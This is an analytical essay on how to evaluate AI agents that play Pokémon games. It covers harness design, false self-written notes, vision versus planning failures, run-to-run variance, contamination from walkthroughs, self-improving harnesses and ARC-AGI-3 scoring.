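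*Gemini 2.5* reports a related problem. The agent tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans once its history grew well beyond 100,000 tokens. The report calls this observation anecdotal, but it fits the self-conditioning experiments in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*.

False notes can do more damage than a moment of confusion, because they remain after the harness deletes the history. In an early version of the *FireRed* replication's harness, a small Qwen model wrote in its notes that movement failed in every direction. It relied on that note for more than 1,800 turns, although it could have seen on the screen that the note was wrong, until the developer gave up on the run. The prompt now includes a warning that notes are guesses, which the model should test again if it seems stuck.

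Models can also delete useful notes. According to one viewer, Opus 4.6 wrote down what the switches in Victory Road looked like, which helped with later puzzles, and then deleted the note while tidying its files. *On getting unstuck* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7, when asked what its stuck periods had in common, answered that it had written down a false belief and then acted as if it were true. This explanation is plausible, but a model doesn't remember its games in a new conversation, so its answer is no better evidence than any other reader's interpretation of the record.

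Claude 3.7 Sonnet had trouble keeping two goals in mind. It could train its team or move through the story, but when it tried to do both, it stopped training as soon as its Pokémon were moderately injured. Opus 4.7 gave up on goals too readily. When it struggled in Rock Tunnel, a dark cave, it left to get the ability to light up caves, which it didn't need because the harness already marked the walkable tiles. But leaving had helped Opus 4.5 at the fourth gym, so more persistence isn't always better. An agent has to judge for itself whether it is close to a solution, because the screen doesn't show this.

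The Gemini report also describes a pattern in Gemini's output that it calls "panic", though this is not evidence of fear. When its Pokémon were low on health, Gemini's reasoning kept returning to the need to heal or escape. Its play got worse at the same time, and for long stretches it failed to use its pathfinding tool. Viewers saw something similar in Claude models with access to the move Dig, which takes the player out of a cave. The models used it when they got confused, which undid puzzles they had already solved.

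### The missed Gold Teeth

Opus 4.5's run provides the best example of an early omission with a late consequence. The player needs to collect two things in a park called the Safari Zone. One is the item that teaches Surf, which lets a Pokémon carry the player across water. The other is a set of Gold Teeth lying on the ground. Returning them to the park's warden earns the player the item that teaches Strength, which lets a Pokémon push boulders. The player can't finish Victory Road without a Pokémon that knows Strength.

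Opus 4.5 completed the Safari Zone in about 8,000 steps. It took Surf but ignored the Gold Teeth, although it had mentioned the Strength item before and knew it could trade the teeth for it. This did no harm for a long time, as the next major obstacle, a mansion on Cinnabar Island, didn't require Strength. It spent about 112,000 steps there trying to work out which switches opened which barriers. It realised that it had to go back for the teeth only after the mansion, and then followed its stored notes to them without much trouble.

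By then, the harness had long since deleted the original visit from the agent's history. To recover, Opus 4.5 had to recognise that an ability was missing, know where to get it and find the way. It got the route from its notes, and its general knowledge of the game probably helped with the rest. Earlier models might never have managed all three. This was poor planning, since a person who knew about the trade would have picked up the teeth on the first visit, but the agent only had to make a return trip.

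The same habit caused a much longer delay in the headquarters of Silph Co., a company in the game. Opus 4.5 generally treated items on the ground as worthless, but to get through the building it needed a key card that was lying on the floor. It searched for weeks, sometimes dismissing the card as an irrelevant character, and used just over 50,000 steps before it picked the card up for no obvious reason. In the Safari Zone it could return to a known place, but here it had no record of where the card was, so each failure to notice it led to another search. The delay a mistake causes therefore depends heavily on what the agent has written down.

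### Poor vision or poor planning?

Hershey named Claude's poor vision as one of the main reasons it struggled in 2025. Bradshaw thought poor vision might have been the main obstacle for every model he had watched. *Research Notes*, an account of experiments with Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on *Pokémon Red*, calls the models' vision "Really Bad". Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, said in NYU Tandon's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge* that a language model's first problem in a game is understanding what the pixels mean.

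Victory Road seems to confirm this. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both got stuck there, and *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* says neither could see the switches they had to push the boulders onto. Opus 4.6 solved the first puzzle by trying every tile the boulder could reach. Opus 4.7 had better vision, saw the switches without using its new zoom tool, and finished the game.

But a viewer who followed the same runs disputes that account, saying that Opus 4.6 often noticed the switch as an unusual tile and considered what it might be, then dismissed it as an item or floor decoration. If he is right, the failure was at least partly one of reasoning, since an unusual tile is the obvious place to try pushing a boulder. Opus 4.7 also needed more than good vision. In one puzzle, it had the switch's position in both its notes and its saved screenshots, but still took nearly a day to realise that it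 should keep pushing the boulder left.

Poor vision alone also doesn't easily explain how many steps Opus 4.5's run took. It is a better explanation for the trouble at the final barrier in Victory Road than for most of the time spent getting there. Silph Co. and the mansion account for about 162,000 of the run's 230,000 steps, or 70%. In Silph Co., the harness put small text labels on items and people, so the agent had a clue even if it couldn't make out the picture. In the mansion, the agent failed to connect its own switch presses with the barriers that moved, and it filled its notes with mistakes.

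Gemini's results support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Zhang's harness translated the screen into text, and when he removed the images for part of the game, the agent played about as well as before. Even with most of the vision problem removed, the second run took almost 16 times as long as Bradshaw's human average. Some of that gap is time the model spent reasoning before each action, so bad planning can't explain all of it.

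GPT-5.1's run of *Crystal* is the best evidence for the other side. With a good map and instructions to explore each area first, it finished the game, taking about three times as long as a human player. A map compensates for poor vision, but also for poor memory and a poor sense of direction, so this result doesn't show which weakness matters most.

These weaknesses also make each other worse. An agent that can't see whether a barrier has opened will record the wrong state in its notes and then plan from them. To test how much of the delay comes from poor vision, an evaluator could run one model in the mansion several times with normal screenshots and several more times with an added line of text listing the open barriers. If the added text cut the time there from 112,000 steps to a few thousand, poor vision would be the main cause of the delay. Nobody appears to have tried this.

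It is also hard to compare models with people. Bradshaw wrote in 2025 that Claude played worse than a six-year-old and lacked executive function, the ability to set priorities and keep track of goals. One reader replied that at eight or nine he had failed to get out of the first room, because he didn't realise he had to stand on the carpet and press down. The reader suspected that Claude's executive function might even match a person's and that its real problem was memory and vision. Bradshaw answered that people get unstuck much faster because they try new things and learn from their mistakes. His criticism was fair of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which once spent 78 hours in Mt. Moon, but Opus 4.5 got through the same cave in about 1,000 steps.

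### Why one playthrough is weak evidence

Luck can have a large effect on a run. When Opus 4.7 found the item that teaches Dig, its team happened to be full and none of its Pokémon could learn the move, so it later threw the item away. This meant it couldn't use Dig to leave Victory Road and reset the puzzles, which earlier Claude models might have done. Viewers disagree about whether this saved the run or only saved some time. Gemini once failed in the Safari Zone because its bag was full and it couldn't accept an item it needed.

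Obstacles like the one in Silph Co. make the total length of a run especially unpredictable. Suppose that an agent wanders around a building and has the same small chance at every step of finding the key, with an average search of 50,000 steps. The chance that it is still searching after *t* steps is then

*e*^(−*t*/50,000)

About one run in ten would find the key within 5,300 steps, and another one in ten would need more than 115,000. The same model could therefore take more than 20 times as many steps in one run as in another, without any change in its ability.

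This arithmetic also helps to judge the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. If the 50,000 steps in Silph Co. and the 112,000 in the mansion were typical for Opus 4.5, it would get through both buildings in under 30,000 steps only about 6% of the time. Opus 4.6 needed about 30,000 steps for the whole journey to Victory Road. The newer model is probably better, but the difference between two runs could still be luck, and the calculation assumes that the harness made no difference.

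A completed game is even less informative about reliability. If a model finishes once in one attempt, the standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. A single completion does show that the model can finish under those conditions, which no earlier Claude model had done.

In April 2025, Bradshaw estimated that a rigorous test would need at least ten full playthroughs, which would take perhaps a year, and that new models would have replaced the old ones by then. Ten consecutive runs as long as Gemini's first would take 339 days. The estimate is now too pessimistic for the fastest agents. At GPT-5.1's pace, ten runs would take 45 days consecutively, or less than a week in parallel.

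Cost is a more lasting problem. *Research Notes* gives it as a reason for providing Claude with more help, since getting through Mt. Moon might take 50,000 steps and cost about $1,500. The developers of the Claude, Gemini and GPT streams each had free access to only one company's models, which helps explain why nobody had run all three through the whole game with the same harness by the end of 2025. Past runs of one model family can't simply be pooled either, because the developers kept changing the tools between runs. The number of Fable 5 runs is unknown, so Anthropic's video could show the model's only attempt at *FireRed* or the best of twenty.

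## How much of a Pokémon result belongs to the harness?

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet played Pokémon with different harnesses, which makes their results hard to compare. In April 2025, Gemini had got nearly twice as far through the game, in about 68,000 actions to Claude's 215,000, or about six times as much progress per action. A smaller problem with the comparison is that Claude had been stuck since reaching its latest milestone at about 118,000 actions. Counting only its actions up to that point reduces the ratio to about three and a half.

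### What Gemini had that Claude lacked

Gemini received a text map of the area and more detailed text labels than Claude did, which was an advantage because neither model could read the screen well. Claude's navigator could reach only tiles on the current screen, so Claude had to pick a series of intermediate points to cross a large cave. Both models found it very hard to plan a way around a wall.

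On 14 April, Joel Zhang, the developer of the Gemini harness, gave Gemini a pathfinder that could plan a route across any part of the map it had already explored. The pathfinder was a second copy of Gemini, which Zhang instructed to carry out a breadth-first search in its reasoning. This method lists every tile one step from the character, then every tile two steps away, and so on until it reaches the destination, and then traces the route back. The tool got Gemini through a maze in Team Rocket's hideout. Zhang also tried simply telling Gemini to stay on that floor and solve the maze, but it left anyway.

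If a developer adds a tool whenever the agent gets stuck, the finished run is hard to interpret. The agent will eventually reach the end as long as each obstacle has some fix, so the result depends on the developer's skill and patience as well as on the model. Gemini's second run is better evidence because it used the finished harness, but Zhang had still developed the helpers by watching Gemini fail at the same game.

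Zhang said that his stream did not show Gemini to be the better player, and he saw no obvious difference between Gemini and Claude. Another developer, who tried models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in his own harness, found the differences fairly subtle. Gemini was slightly better at identifying objects and clearly better at making a map, while Claude gave up hopeless goals sooner. Without a refined harness, models from all three companies had trouble leaving the bedroom where the game begins.

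Step counts within the Claude stream have a similar problem because Opus 4.7 could press more buttons per turn than earlier models. If a corridor takes 20 button presses, an agent that can press five per turn needs four turns, while one that can press ten needs two, even though it plays no better.

### One route for everyone

In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the model's effect from the harness's by giving everyone the same task. Their 2025 competition for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, had one track for Pokémon battles and another for speedrunning, or finishing a game as fast as possible. Speedrunning agents played *Pokémon Emerald*, a later game with its own map and story, from the start until they beat the first gym leader. The organisers chose this short stretch so that teams could afford to run it often, though it still takes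 hundreds or thousands of actions.

An agent's score is the share of the route's 15 milestones it reaches, and agents that reach all 15 are ranked by time. Unlike in the Claude and Gemini streams, the game does not pause while the agent thinks, so a slow model loses time even if all its decisions are good.

Karten and colleagues also describe each harness along five dimensions. *State* is the information the model gets about the game, *tools* are the actions and helpers it can call, and *memory* is what the harness stores for the model. *Feedback* is how the system checks its own decisions, and *fine-tuning* is any further training for the game. The table compares five harnesses, as they stood in mid-2025, on the first three dimensions. None of them used fine-tuning.

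| Harness | State | Tools | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Plays Pokémon | Screenshot, location, walkable tiles, team | Pathfinder, notes | Summaries and notes |
| GPT Plays Pokémon | Screenshot, location, team, money, tile colours | Buttons, minimap the model builds itself | List of goals, notepad |
| Gemini Plays Pokémon | Screenshot, positions of objects, tile properties | Pathfinder, code, tools the model writes itself | Notepad, map markers, mental map |
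| General coding agents | Screenshot, map, team, bag | Buttons, pathfinder | Context window |
| PokéAgent (the organisers' own) | Screenshot, map, team, bag | Pathfinder, memory, self-checking and others | Store of facts, recent actions |

In the organisers' harness, a central agent plans the route and calls on specialised helpers. One handles battles, one solves gym puzzles, one works out why the agent is stuck, and one checks whether an objective is complete. The last of these guards against errors like Claude's false conclusion that it had got through Mt. Moon. The organisers also tried giving the agent access to Pokémon wikis, but left them out because it sometimes played worse after finding contradictory information or following advice for a different version of the game.

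Karten and colleagues regard feedback as the main difference between their harness and earlier ones, which they say gave the model no explicit way to evaluate its own decisions. That is a little unfair to Hershey, whose early 2025 harness had a second model check Claude's notes for contradictions.

The next table shows times to the first badge. Anthonys, Deepest, Heatz and Hamburg PokéRunners are teams from the competition. The last two rows show results from the organisers' tests with their shared harness.

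| Player | Method | Time (hours:minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Top human speedrunner | – | 0:18 |
| Heatz (winner) | Scripts by a language model, then reinforcement learning | 0:40 |
| Hamburg PokéRunners | Reinforcement learning | 1:15 |
| Average human | – | 1:22 |
| Anthonys | Language model, prompts for seven phases, pathfinder | 1:29 |
| Deepest | Gemini 2.5 Flash, guidebook, pathfinder | 2:04 |
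| Gemini 3 Flash | Shared harness | About 2:24 (mean) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Shared harness | 6:25 to 20:45 |

Only six of the 22 teams reached all 15 milestones. Models without a harness completed about 0% of the route. They wandered, repeated failed actions, or got stuck in conversations with game characters. These models had no added support for perception, memory or planning, though some software must still have pressed the buttons.

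The results for coding agents are more informative about coherence. The organisers connected Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which are general harnesses for programming, to the game and gave them a map and a pathfinder. The agents still lost track of the task over thousands of decisions and often misjudged how far they had got. The same underlying models succeeded in the organisers' harness. Unlike the 2025 streams, this comparison keeps the model fixed and changes the harness. It suggests that how a harness handles memory and plans can determine whether a model finishes.

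With the harness fixed, the choice of model also made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs took between 2.7 and 8.6 times as long as Gemini 3 Flash's average. Some of that gap may reflect how fast each model produces text, because the clock keeps running while it does. Sonnet's slowest run took more than three times as long as its fastest, so a single run would have been a poor guide to its ability.

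We also can't assume that a shared harness is neutral. Google DeepMind helped fund the project, and Google Cloud provided computing power. If the developers did most of their testing with Gemini models, the harness may suit those models better. Testing the same models in a shared harness built by another group would show whether the ranking holds.

Deepest's result shows how much a good harness can make up for an older model. The team used Gemini 2.5 Flash and finished about 20 minutes faster than the average for the newer Gemini 3 Flash in the organisers' harness. Deepest's agent had no access to the game's map data, and its pathfinder used only the tiles it had already seen. But the team gave it a guidebook with advice for each milestone, including which starting Pokémon to choose against the first gym leader, and pictures of buildings it would need to find. The comparison is rough because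 it sets one competition entry against an average of several runs.

Heatz's winning time is weak evidence of how well a language model plays Pokémon, because separate neural networks played the run. Beforehand, the team had a language model divide the route into small goals and write a script for each one. When a script failed, the model read a log of what had happened and revised the script. The team then trained the networks to imitate the scripts and improved the networks by reinforcement learning, in which a program practises repeatedly and learns to favour actions that lead to reward. The trained networks found shorter routes and skipped unnecessary battles.

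Such networks can beat the average human because they have practised the same route many times, as a speedrunner would, but their skill may not carry over to other parts of the game. Hamburg PokéRunners found that training on one part helped with another mostly in very basic navigation, and the team eventually trained several small networks and switched between them during the run.

The ranking also depends on whether the game pauses while agents think. Heatz took 1,608 actions at about 1.5 seconds each, while Deepest took 649 at about 11.5 seconds each. If the game had paused, as it does in the streams, Deepest might have looked like the better player. An action can include several button presses, so even this count depends partly on the tools.

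Karten and colleagues conclude that their results measure the model and the harness jointly, and their data support this. Nobody can express the harness's share as a percentage, because the models achieved almost nothing without a harness and the harness could do nothing on its own. An evaluator can measure how much the score changes when one of them changes and the other stays the same.

### An agent that rewrites its own harness

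Viewers of the streams suggested in 2025 that a capable model might be able to build its own harness, but others doubted that the models of the time understood their own weaknesses well enough. Continual Harness, a system that Seth Karten and other researchers at Princeton and Google DeepMind published in 2026, tested the idea on *Pokémon Red* and *Emerald*.

According to Gitpedia's *Continual harness*, a copy of the project's documentation, the agent starts with screenshots, a text map and the buttons. After a set number of steps, 50 by default, a component called the Refiner reads the record of recent play. The Refiner is the same model as the player, in a different role. It looks for signs of failure, such as walking in circles, tool calls that didn't work, goals on which the agent has made no progress, and places it has failed to explore. It then makes four sets of changes:

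1. It rewrites the agent's instructions to address the failures it found.
2. It creates, edits or deletes sub-agents, which are helpers for tasks that keep coming up.
3. It saves successful sequences of actions as reusable skills and repairs any skill whose code has failed.
4. It fills gaps in the agent's memory, updates old entries and gives less prominence to places the agent has left behind.

The game continues from where it was, so the agent has to improve while dealing with the consequences of its earlier mistakes. Reinforcement learning usually lets a program try the same stretch many times.

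The researchers compared this system with a minimal harness and with the organisers' hand-built one, which includes a damage calculator, a table of which types of attack work best against which Pokémon, and a prepared list of objectives. One way to express the result is

share of gap closed = (*S*<sub>self</sub> − *S*<sub>min</sub>) / (*S*<sub>expert</sub> − *S*<sub>min</sub>)

where the three scores are those of the same model with the self-written, minimal and hand-built harness. If a model reached 40% of the milestones with the minimal harness, 90% with the hand-built one and 70% with its own, it would have closed 60% of the gap. These numbers are invented. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a later paper on agents that modify their own harnesses, summarises the actual finding as closing the majority of the gap when the agent starts from scratch.

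That holds only for models that are good enough. With Gemini 3 Pro, Continual Harness matched the alternative on some measures and beat it on the rest. With Gemini Flash, results varied widely. With the weakest model, Flash-Lite, the agent did worse than with the minimal harness and stalled below 20%. A weak model that misdiagnoses its failures can fill its instructions and memory with bad advice, much as agents in the streams were misled by their own false notes. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* describes a similar pattern in programming. With Gemini 3 Pro, an agent that writes its own tools while it works solved 77.4% of a standard set of software problems, but the small model GPT-5-Nano did 68% worse, in relative terms, when it tried to improve itself this way.

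If Gemini 3 Pro can write most of the useful parts of a hand-built harness itself, results from a minimal harness that doesn't let it do so understate what the model can do. The researchers still contributed a good deal, since they designed the refinement process and decided which failures it should look for. But that guidance would be useful in many tasks, unlike a table of Pokémon types.

The system also had the text map from the start, although *Continual Harness*, Karten's post about adapting the system to the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, says that it began the Pokémon games without hand-crafted tools or domain-specific scaffolding. A text map was one of Gemini's main advantages over Claude in 2025, so the results don't show that a model could have made up for poor vision by itself.

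Continual Harness can also begin a run with the memory, skills and instructions from an earlier one, and either keep them fixed or continue improving them. An agent that starts this way may already know the route, so its score measures something different from the score of a first attempt. Evaluators should report the two separately.

### Should the harness be part of the test?

People who prefer a minimal harness point out that finishing a Pokémon game is not in itself impressive for a computer. In 2017, a purpose-built program completed *Pokémon Red* in 1 hour 48 minutes, faster than any human run until the following year. A small neural network trained specifically for the game finished it in February 2025. Language models playing Pokémon are interesting because nobody built them to play it. Each helper a developer adds does some of the model's work, and with enough helpers, the test mainly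 measures the developer's programming skill. Hershey reportedly had the same concern about his own harness.

The argument for testing the model and harness together is that people use them together. A company that buys a coding agent gets the model with file search, saved notes and a way to run tests, and it wants to know how well the whole package works. A test with a minimal harness may badly underestimate that. It may also fail to rank the models if every one scores 0%.

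The effect of a harness depends largely on the kind of help it gives. These benchmarks are meant to measure long-term coherence, but an agent that can't see a door may fail however coherent it is. A text map removes part of that problem, which makes the score a better measure of coherence. A helper that decides whether a goal is complete makes the score a worse measure, because tracking one's progress accurately is part of coherence. A harness could therefore give a lot of help with perception but little with memory and planning. People arguing over "minimal" harnesses tend to just count the tools, which overlooks the difference between these kinds of help.

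Human help during a run is harder to defend. Engineers also repair real systems that fail, so a test with a developer on call can be realistic. But a buyer would need to know how much of the developer's time the result took, because a run can reach the same victory screen after two small corrections or two hundred.

The harness can also change how far apart two models appear. Suppose model A reaches 20% of the milestones with a minimal harness and 80% with a rich one, while model B reaches 60% and 90%. The gap is 40 points with the minimal harness and 10 with the rich one. The first figure would matter to a researcher who wants to know what the models can do alone, and the second to a customer who will use the rich harness anyway.

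| Test design | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Same minimal harness for every model | What can the model do with little help? | Every model may fail, or poor vision may hide good planning |
| Same rich harness for every model | Which model does best with this particular help? | The harness may suit one model better |
| Each model in its developer's best harness | What can the model and developer achieve together? | Nobody can tell which of them deserves the credit |
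| Harness that the model improves itself | Can the model find and repair its own weaknesses? | A weak model may make things worse |
| Harness that a person changes during the run | Can the model finish if someone keeps helping? | The amount of help is hard to measure |

The Claude and Gemini streams of 2025 were closest to the third and fifth designs, but many people interpreted them as if they followed the first. The PokéAgent organisers used the second design when they tested five models with one harness. Their competition follows the third, since each team brought its own system.

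No single harness is likely to suit every task. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports on work that measured how much an agent loses by using one harness for a mixed stream of tasks, and the loss never fell to zero. An evaluator can address this by testing each model in at least two harnesses and publishing all the scores. If the models rank the same in each harness, the conclusion depends less on the choice of harness.

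### Fable 5 with screenshots only

Claude Fable 5's completion of *FireRed* in June 2026 weakens one of the main arguments for rich harnesses. In 2025, a test without maps or navigation aids would have been of little use to evaluators because every model got stuck almost immediately. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 finished without either. Gemini's completion of *Blue* with a simpler harness earlier in 2026 also weakens the argument. A minimal test can now distinguish models that finish a game from models that get stuck in the first room.

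Fable 5's result doesn't contradict the 0% that Karten and colleagues reported in March, because they tested earlier models on a different game that didn't pause. A model that plays from screenshots can still have a harness. In the independent replication, Fable 5 had help with memory but none with navigation. It is unclear how much of that help Anthropic's run used.

The replication suggests that newer models can do without help much of what the harness did in 2025. Fable 5 took 1,785 turns to win its first badge, while Deepest's agent, which had a guidebook and a pathfinder, took 649 actions in *Emerald*. The games differ, and a turn may not be quite equivalent to an action, but a factor of less than three is small compared with the difference between finishing the route and completing 0% of it.

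We can't tell from this whether Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the better player, or how much a rich harness would still help Fable 5, which may waste many turns that a pathfinder would save. The second question would be fairly easy to test, because the software documented by Gitpedia includes both a vision-only agent, with no map or pathfinder, and the full PokéAgent harness. An evaluator could run Fable 5 ten times with each on the *Emerald* route and record actions as well as time, so that slow reasoning doesn't count as bad play. The 20 runs would cost about $1,300, based on the $65.40 that the replication paid to reach its first badge and assuming that the full harness costs about as much per run. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

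## Do models play from skill or from remembered walkthroughs?

Even when a harness supplies only screenshots, a model still gets help from its training data. Fans have been publishing walkthroughs of the early Pokémon games for more than twenty years, and language models are trained on text from the web, so a model may have learned the route before it starts playing.

Contamination means that a model's training data included a test's content or solutions. In an exam of short questions, a model that has memorised an answer gets the point without needing the ability being tested. A Pokémon walkthrough gives away less, because it names the next town but doesn't list the buttons to press when the character is stuck behind a ledge. Contamination therefore makes a Pokémon run easier by an unknown amount, but the agent still has to take thousands of steps itself.

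A vending agent also starts with useful knowledge, such as which drinks sell and what they cost. That seems fair, since a human shopkeeper knows these things too. This knowledge may have helped more in the first Vending-Bench than it would in a real shop, because GPT-4o made up each product's reference price, and another model that learned from similar text would probably guess similar prices.

Knowledge of the benchmark itself would be harder to defend. Andon Labs has published the system prompt of Vending-Bench 2 and written about its dishonest suppliers and price-sensitive customers. Newer models may have been trained on this material, but nobody appears to have measured whether that raises scores. An evaluator could test this by changing the hidden rules, for example by making customers loyal to one brand, and checking which models lose the most money.

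### Oak's Parcel, 141 turns early

The best evidence about Pokémon comes from Qingze Hu, an independent developer who tested Anthropic's claim that Claude Fable 5 had finished *FireRed* from screenshots alone. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* recounts that Hu was ready to report a plain success before reading the model's notes and reasoning from start to finish.

At turn 78, just after choosing its first Pokémon, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its rival would pick Charmander and challenge it to a battle. After the battle, it planned to walk to Viridian City, collect "Oak's Parcel" from the shop and take it back to Professor Oak. The game did not mention the parcel until turn 219. At turn 1,725, the model recognised an opponent as the boy in *FireRed* who talks about his shorts and tried to recall which Pokémon he uses, though neither his line about shorts nor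 his team was on the screen.

The game was in Chinese, but the model used the official English names in its notes and reasoning, including "Viridian" 304 times. These names must have come from training.

Hu had told the model in the prompt not to rely on its memory of Pokémon games and to trust only the screen and its notes. Hu doubts that any prompt could enforce this, because even recognising a health bar depends on earlier knowledge. The model did check its predictions against the screen, as a sensible player would, but it still had the advantage of knowing what to look for.

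The notes are better evidence than the reasoning, because Hu saw the reasoning only in summary and it may not describe what happens inside the model. But we can tell that the parcel's name didn't come from the game without knowing how the model works internally.

We can't tell from the notes how much time this knowledge saved. For comparison, Hu ran the same model and harness on a Chinese version of *Pokémon Crystal*. In 763 turns and three starts from the beginning, Fable 5 never got past Route 29, near the start of the game. In *FireRed*, it had delivered the parcel by turn 278. It knew which town to visit in *Crystal* but couldn't find the way, and Hu concludes that it remembers *FireRed* in more detail. That is possible, but *Crystal* was made for an older console with a smaller, coarser picture, so the model may have failed to see the gap in the ledges.

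### A game without a walkthrough

Hu then looked for a game that the model could not have memorised. Hu's *The Brave Wanderer* describes a run of *Pokémon Team Rocket Edition*, a fan-made game released in January 2026, in which the player is a recruit in Team Rocket, a criminal gang. The model was again Fable 5, which played in Chinese from screenshots and its own notes, with a limit of 2,000 turns.

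The run reached its limit about halfway through the first mission of the prologue. The table compares this with the *FireRed* run. The play times are Hu's estimates of how long a person would take to get as far.

| Over 2,000 turns | *FireRed* | Fan-made game |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in human play time | 2.5–3 hours | 40–60 minutes |
| Text the model produced (tokens) | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
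| Uses of the word "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |
| Repeated frames | 8% | 11% |
| Updates to notes | 68 | 66 |

Measured in human play time, Fable 5 got 2.5 to 4.5 times as far in *FireRed* as in the fan-made game. Hu also gives a tenfold gap in the share of the story completed, but that figure is misleading because the fan-made game is much longer. The count of "blocked" also exaggerates the difference, because the model wrote more overall. Per token, it used the word about 1.9 times as often.

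Fable 5 was just as diligent without a walkthrough. It kept updating its notes, and after losing to another recruit it wrote a battle plan, trained its team and won the rematch. It mainly struggled to find its way around. At turn 456, it stood in front of a building it said looked like a Pokémon Center, then walked on. At turn 1,570, it received a quest that required going to the Pokémon Center on that island, but it returned to the gang's base instead. At turn 1,968, it was still guessing where the Center was.

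Either a walkthrough or a note at turn 456 would have solved this problem. The same weakness may well have been present in *FireRed*, where remembering the towns would have reduced its effect. Poor record-keeping can therefore go unnoticed when a model finishes a famous game.

The comparison has serious limits. One hobbyist ran each game once, and a single hard maze can easily make two runs of the same model differ by a factor of three. Hu also points out that the gang's warehouse is a much harder maze than the opening of *FireRed*. Hu describes the harness as the same, but its instructions may have differed, because Hu revised the advice on notes and button presses for another game between the two runs.

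The fan-made game wasn't entirely unfamiliar either. Its opening reuses the map of a warehouse that players visit late in *FireRed*, and Fable 5 recalled that the original warehouse had doors with passwords. Fable 5's slow progress there could mean that it remembers late areas poorly, or that remembering a place helps less than Hu believes.

Hu plans to test *FireRed* with a rearranged map, so that the game looks familiar but the model's memory of it is misleading. Another option would be to keep the fan-made game unchanged and add a walkthrough to the prompt in half the runs, so that the mazes would be equally hard in both conditions. Ten runs of each kind would cost about $2,300 at the price of Hu's run. A guide in the prompt is probably easier to follow than one half-remembered from training, so the result would be closer to an upper limit on how much memory helps.

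### Knowing the route and following it

The organisers of the PokéAgent competition see much less of a problem. Their announcement, *The PokéAgent Challenge*, even counts Pokémon's internet presence as a strength because it gives participants plenty of data and reference material. Karten and colleagues accept that models have read a great deal about Pokémon, but they argue that using this knowledge over many turns, with only part of the game visible, is fundamentally different from the recognition and retrieval tasks on which contamination usually inflates scores.

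Karten and colleagues have good evidence that knowledge of the game isn't enough. The models they tested completed about 0% of the *Emerald* route without a harness, however much they had read about it. The researchers report that even agents with a harness had trouble working out where they were and how far away things were, and a walkthrough is of little use to an agent that doesn't know where it is.

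Hu's *Kimi K3 Plays Pokémon FireRed with Vision Alone* reports that Kimi K3 also predicted Oak's Parcel before it appeared and knew which kind of Pokémon the rival would choose. Yet after 1,999 actions it was only midway through Viridian Forest, which Fable 5 had reached by about action 700. So knowing about the parcel can't alone explain Fable 5's speed. Hu thinks the difference is memory of the maps, which K3 lacked, but Fable 5 may also just be the better player.

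Knowing the plot may even have hurt K3. While rewriting its notes, the model left out the fact that it had already delivered the parcel. It then wrote that its next step was to collect the parcel from the shop, which would have been correct earlier in the game. It spent a few hundred actions on this detour before it realized from its team that the notes were wrong.

But remembering a walkthrough can raise a model's score even if it isn't enough to play the game. Knowing the route helps an agent a lot if it can move around freely, but not if it can't get out of the first room. Most of the models that Karten and colleagues tested were stuck in this way when they had no harness. Fable 5 is closer to moving freely, so their argument has become weaker as models have improved.

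They also describe playing *Emerald* as outside what the models had learned in training, which is doubtful for newer models. In *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only*, Hu reports a run of *Sapphire*, which is set in the same region as *Emerald* and has the same first gym leader. Fable 5 wrote down the route to her gym at turn 298, and before entering a wood it predicted the fight and the meeting inside. It won the badge at about turn 1,110, faster than in *FireRed*, though with the revised instructions. It also misidentified the game throughout as *Ruby*, the sister game, and never checked.

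Remembered routes could change the ranking of models as well as their scores, because some models remember more than others. When Hu had a much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, play *FireRed*, it named three starting Pokémon from the wrong games. Hu suggests quizzing several models on obscure details of *FireRed*. This would cost almost nothing and show whether the models that play best also remember most, although larger models might do better at both even if remembering more doesn't help them play.

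For now, completing *FireRed* is good evidence that a model can carry out a familiar plan over a very long time. That is part of long-term coherence, and many jobs consist of following a known procedure. Completing the game is much weaker evidence that the model could work out a plan in an environment nobody has described.

### New games without instructions

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is designed to keep this kind of knowledge from helping. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation built it to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, and set up its own studio to produce small puzzle games for it (*ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, an undo button and a click. It isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to discover both by trying things.

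The designers used no words, numbers or familiar symbols, such as a picture of a key. They allowed only very basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide. They also checked the games for similarity, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are for testing commercial models and 55 are for a competition, and both sets deliberately differ from the public games.

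The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. If people typically finish a level in *h* actions and the agent takes *a*, then

level score = (*h*/*a*)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. An agent that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. An agent that finishes the first three at human pace and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it took twice as many actions on those levels, it would score 10%.

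The foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the games, but it could include a game if as few as two of the ten people who tried it finished every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but it based the estimate on the foundation's game records.

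### Astra's two scores

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same 55 games. EconoTimes (2026) still reported these two results for Astra in late October.

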